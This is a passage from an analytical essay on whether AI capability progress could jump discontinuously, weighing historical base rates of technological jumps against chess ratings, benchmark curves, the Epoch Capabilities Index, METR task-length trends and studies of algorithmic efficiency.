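A critic objected that the effort argument depends on how one defines a field. In 1903 few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but more were working on flight in general, which included balloons and airships. If a small group suddenly built very advanced AI using a new method, someone who accepts Christiano's argument could say that few people had been working on that method, even though many had been working on AI. No outcome would then count as evidence against the argument.

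The obvious remedy is to choose the field's boundary before seeing the outcome. One defender of the argument pointed out that progress should be jumpier in narrow fields than in broad ones, because jumps in the parts of a broad field average out. If a field has 100 equally important parts and one of them gets ten years ahead of its trend, the whole field gets ahead by about a tenth of a year. The critic accepted this but noted that some parts matter much more than others. By some measures the Manhattan Project was a small jump in overall military technology, but it still changed warfare. A forecaster worried about one dangerous ability should therefore define the field around that ability, even if AI in general is likely to progress more smoothly.

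Effort can also increase suddenly, as it did in the Manhattan Project. Shah roughly estimated what would have happened if the United States had secretly run an AI project on that scale for five years. It would have cost about $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much as the largest known projects, which cost about $100 million. But the computing power used to train the largest AI systems had been growing so fast that the project's lead would have been slightly under four years, short of the ten-year threshold.

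### A jump at one particular point

Shah went well below Sempere's 24 percent mainly because the dispute was specifically about a jump around the time AI first reaches human-level intelligence. If a field's history lasts 100 years and a jump is equally likely at any time, a 24 percent chance of a jump at some point in that history means a 1.2 percent chance of one in a given five-year period.

This estimate may be too low, because a large jump skips many levels of performance at once. For a single milestone, a better guide is the share of progress that comes from large robust discontinuities. That share was 14 percent in the trends that AI Impacts had picked as likely to jump. Sempere's lower estimate of 8 percent implies that such discontinuities are only a quarter as common in technology generally. If that is right, and they are just as large when they occur, their share would be about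 3.5 percent. This is close to Shah's illustrative 5 percent, but only by coincidence.

Shah gave three further reasons for a lower estimate. The effort argument applied to AI, since people had been working hard on it for about 60 years. The jump in dispute was also much larger than most of Sempere's big cases. And nobody could point to anything that seemed likely to cause a jump in AI, whereas he thought people could have foreseen the jumps from nuclear weapons and spaceflight. Together, he said, these reasons would put his estimate far below 5 percent if he ignored the possibility that his whole way of thinking was wrong.

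The last of these reasons is the weakest, and Shah wondered whether it was hindsight. Someone applying his test to explosives in 1935, before most physicists thought nuclear weapons plausible, would have found no likely cause of a jump either.

### Reasons to treat AI as an exception

For AI, Sempere instead raised his rough 10 percent chance of a large robust discontinuity to 30 percent. He also doubled the yearly rate for a technology that does jump, from 1 to 2 percent. Together, these changes raise the chance of a jump within 20 years from about 2 percent to about 10 percent. He said the adjustment drew on his experience as a forecaster and was not principled. He noted that the figures might apply only while humans are doing the research.

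Raising the probability from 10 to 30 percent multiplies the odds by almost four. The evidence about AI would justify that increase only if it were almost four times as likely for a technology that jumps as for one that doesn't. The only evidence Sempere mentioned was that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was "maybe a discontinuity". GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the largest earlier language model, which had come out a few months before.

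Shah considered GPT-3 an almost perfect example of continuous progress. OpenAI had noticed that text prediction improved in a regular pattern as models grew, built a much larger model, and got roughly the improvement it expected. Another commenter replied that GPT-3 might still have been a jump in reasoning or writing code, though he doubted it. GPT-3 is therefore weak support for tripling the rate.

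AI Impacts reviewed several more general arguments that AI is unusually likely to progress discontinuously. One is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, so whoever finds it will make huge progress at once. AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things before, and discontinuities have still been rare. Another is that AI could help improve AI, with each advance speeding up the next. AI Impacts pointed out that such feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast enough to dominate everything else.

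A third argument is that a developer who has built one advanced system can quickly run a huge number of copies. But this is true of nearly all software. A better audio player can spread to many machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. AI Impacts concluded that copying might amplify a jump that had already happened, but probably would not cause one.

A system might also have to match people at every part of a job before it could replace them, and by then it would be far better than them at some parts. Self-driving cars might be superhuman at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to use, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when the cars become common. AI Impacts thought this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another. It also thought that a new technology can usually help people before it replaces them.

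Some of these answers rely on the low base rate itself. If discontinuities are more common than AI Impacts believed in 2018, simple inventions and replacements may have caused more of them than it assumed. AI Impacts also said it would expect more discontinuities if recent AI progress turned out to include a substantial one, on a metric people had already been trying to improve. It had heard claims that AlphaZero, a program that learned to play several board games, was an example, but had not investigated them.

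### Chess and image recognition

AI's past is a narrower reference class than technology in general. The longest good record is for chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in the best rating between 1984 and 2018. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The ratings don't include Deep Blue, which ran on special hardware, but they show that ordinary programs improved steadily through the years when computers overtook people.

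The biggest jump in the ratings came in 2008 and was worth four years of progress. (An earlier AI Impacts article put it at just over five years, in 2007.) Part of the jump was an artefact of the test, because the association began using much faster computers at about the time that a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists also showed a large jump then, without a change of hardware, so the program was responsible for some of the improvement.

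People often cite AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition competition in 2012, as an example of a sudden breakthrough in AI. It mislabelled 16.4 percent of the images, while every team in the contest's first two years had mislabelled at least 25 percent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculated that AlexNet was three years ahead of the earlier trend in the error rate. The lead was four years when calculated from the logarithm of the error rate, and six when calculated from one divided by the error rate.

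The earlier trend consisted of a single year's improvement, so none of these figures is reliable. The first figure, for the raw error rate, also had a low ceiling, since by rough arithmetic even a program that made no mistakes would have been only about ten years ahead. AlexNet is therefore poor evidence that AI progress is smooth, although it shows that a famous breakthrough can fall short of the ten-year standard.

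### Benchmarks with a late burst

Two cases are too few for a base rate. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. They covered computer vision and language, and kept every record that had at least five record-setting results over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. A program then sorted the curves by shape:

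| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then little further progress | 378 | 35% |
| Little progress, then a late burst | 241 | 22% |

Ott and colleagues concluded that progress on benchmarks was rather unpredictable and prone to bursts. They thought the bursts probably came from both sudden gains in ability and flaws in how researchers use benchmarks.

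The 22 percent shouldn't be treated as a base rate of jumps in AI, even though it is close to Sempere's 24 percent. The researchers stretched every curve to the same height and length before sorting, so a curve's shape doesn't show how many years of progress a burst was worth. For example, if a score rises from 50 to 54 percent over four years and then to 60 percent in the fifth, the curve ends in a burst, but the last result is only five years ahead of the earlier trend.

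Missing data could also have created some of the bursts. Ott and colleagues looked for record-setting results in a random sample of papers and estimated that their source contained only about a third of such results. To estimate how many of the 241 curves contain a discontinuity, a researcher could take a random sample of the curves, fill in the missing results and apply the years-ahead formula.

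### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks don't last long enough to show a trend, because models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets around this by combining scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI notes that a score on the index is an abstract number on its own. But the index lets one compare models released years apart, and so apply the years-ahead formula to the record.

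OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, so the record rose by about 3.3 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It scored 135.9, according to Epoch AI. The gain of 5.9 points would have taken about 1.8 years at the earlier rate but came in just under three months, so o1-preview was about 1.6 years ahead of the trend.

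The result is sensitive to the choice of trend and to errors in the scores. GPT-4 was so far ahead of its rivals that a trend starting with it makes progress over the following year look slow. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier was improving by about 8 points a year before April 2024, and at that rate o1-preview was only half a year ahead. A smaller model released on the same day, o1-mini, scored slightly higher, at 136.6, but with a 90 percent range of 133.0 to 138.0. On the slower trend that starts with GPT-4, this range puts o1-mini anywhere from 0.7 to 2.2 years ahead, even if the earlier models' scores are exactly right.

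The full version of o1 followed in December 2024 with 142.7 points. If the three models are counted as one advance, that advance was about 3.3 years ahead of the slower trend. Combining the models and using the slower trend both increase the estimate, but it is still only a third of what a discontinuity requires.

The index's scale is also partly a matter of choice. *General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not really the same amount of extra intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. A different scale might widen or narrow the gap between o1-preview and earlier models.

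### A change of slope in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress on the index became 90 percent faster in April 2024, going from about 8 to about 15 points a year. It also mentions that the length of the tasks AI models can complete began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested whether AI progress has sped up by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checking how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two separate straight lines described those three better than alternatives such as a hyperbola.

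This looks like a change of slope. Two separate lines can also have a small step between them, and o1-preview's lead is plausibly such a step. But most of the gain since then has come from the steeper line. At 15 points a year instead of 8, the frontier moves almost 0.9 years further ahead of the old trend each year, so it would take more than 11 years to get ten years ahead without any single jump.

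The date and sharpness of the change are less certain. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the index, notes that its test for acceleration assumes one breakpoint, while real accelerations might be more continuous. Epoch AI also advises caution with scores from before 2023. If those scores are wrong, the old slope and the size of the change may be wrong too.

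### Whether ten years is the right threshold

A ten-year jump in AI would be much more extreme than the word "discontinuity" suggests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 points in November 2025. If Google had released it in September 2024, in place of o1-preview, it would have been about seven years ahead of the slower trend, still short of the ten years required. At today's pace of about 15 points a year, a model would have to gain more than 150 points at once to qualify, compared with the 20 points gained in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

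Even a one-year lead could matter to rivals and governments. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that a typical model stays on top for about seven weeks. At 15 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about two points. A model a year ahead of the trend would be 15 points ahead, about seven times as much.

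A forecaster who lowers the threshold for a discontinuity to one year of progress can't keep the old base rates, because one-year jumps must be far more common, particularly in slow trends such as bridge spans. Someone would have to count the one-year jumps, preferably in technologies that improve about as fast as AI.

If we keep the ten-year threshold and compare AI only with other fast-improving technologies, the base rate of discontinuities appears very low. In Farmer and Lafond's cost data, none of the fast-improving series, such as transistors and DNA sequencing, could contain a single year with ten years' worth of average progress. This is limited evidence about AI, because those series measure costs and often cover only a few decades. But it suggests that ten-year jumps are rare in fast-moving fields partly because they would have to be so large.

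### Recent results that are hard to classify

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that two models had exceeded its trends for cyber abilities. A result above the trend may reflect the start of a steeper trend, a jump, or luck, and only results from later models can show which. A model can also be far above a fast trend but only a short time ahead of it. If an ability doubles every four months, a model four times better than expected is eight months ahead.

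Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve, looks more like a jump. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5 percent at its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

The years-ahead formula is little help here because the test had almost no earlier trend. The July result was 60 times the score at launch, but it can't count as a discontinuity because only one record came before it. By September there were two earlier records, which imply a rate of about 90 points a year. GPT-6 Astra was about three months ahead of that rate. A perfect score would have been only eight months ahead, so the formula could not have detected a ten-year jump in ability on this test.

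The score also depends on the software around the model. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a setup that used OpenAI's features for managing long tasks. The foundation treats the 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other models. Comparing the 99.9 percent with earlier scores would measure a change in the setup as well as in the model.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model can complete about half the time. Globaia, a website that summarises METR's results, reports that this task length grew from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. It doubled about every six months on average. METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable because it has too few tasks that long.

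At that pace, a model one year ahead of the trend would handle tasks about four times as long, or nearly three days of continuous work. METR could not reliably distinguish that model from one on trend using its existing tasks. A model ten years ahead would complete tasks that take a person thousands of years, too long for anyone to time. The smooth record up to 2026 is therefore good evidence about past progress, but METR would need longer tasks to detect a future jump.

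Globaia reports that METR, in a newer assessment dated 5 November 2026, estimated that the pace of progress in AI research inside Anthropic had about doubled. This is relevant to the feedback loop that AI Impacts considered unlikely to dominate, though a doubled pace is a change of slope and not a discontinuity. METR also warned that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Some of the evidence came from unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

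### Whether a few ideas produced most of the gains

AI's measured abilities could improve smoothly even if the methods behind them improve unevenly. Researchers had estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level by a factor of about 22,000. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various innovations to find out where these gains came from.

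Most innovations helped very little, typically by less than a factor of two, and together they saved less when combined than the researchers expected from their separate effects. Two had benefits that grew with the amount of computing power. The first was the switch from LSTMs, the leading neural networks for language before 2017, to Transformers, which nearly all language models now use. The second was a better rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more training data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the gains to the size of models trained in 2023:

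| Innovation | Reduction in computing power | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other innovations they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two ideas account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The researchers conclude that algorithmic progress was more "punctuated" than smooth exponential trends suggest. Sherry and Thompson found a similar pattern of large but infrequent improvements in algorithms generally.

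The exact shares are uncertain. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated to training runs that used about a million times more computing power. They had little earlier work on tuning large LSTMs to draw on, and better tuning might narrow the gap. But the two innovations accounted for most of the gain even when the researchers changed the estimated difference in scaling by 25 percent either way. The study leaves out better training data and stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

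Even a dominant innovation need not be a ten-year jump. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 scale. Algorithms became about 2.1 times as efficient each year on average over the whole period, and at that rate a 77-fold gain equals nearly six years of progress. But that average includes the Transformer, and if efficiency had grown only 1.2-fold a year before 2017, the same gain would equal 24 years of progress. The study did not measure the earlier rate, so we can't tell from it whether the Transformer was a discontinuity in algorithmic efficiency.

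The jump in the best models' performance would have been smaller, because the computing power used to train notable models was also rising about fourfold a year. A developer who had kept using LSTMs could have made up a factor of 77 in about three years by spending more, or somewhat longer because LSTMs fall further behind as they grow. This is one reason progress in AI's abilities can look smoother than progress in its algorithms.

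The apparent rate of progress also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same design, called mixture of experts. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but they remain about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout.

An innovation whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive when researchers first test it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that the most important advances tended to depend on a lot of computing power. In its small-scale experiments, these advances made no difference or slightly reduced performance. A company could therefore miss a large improvement until it finishes an expensive training run, and outsiders who follow published small-scale experiments might have little warning.
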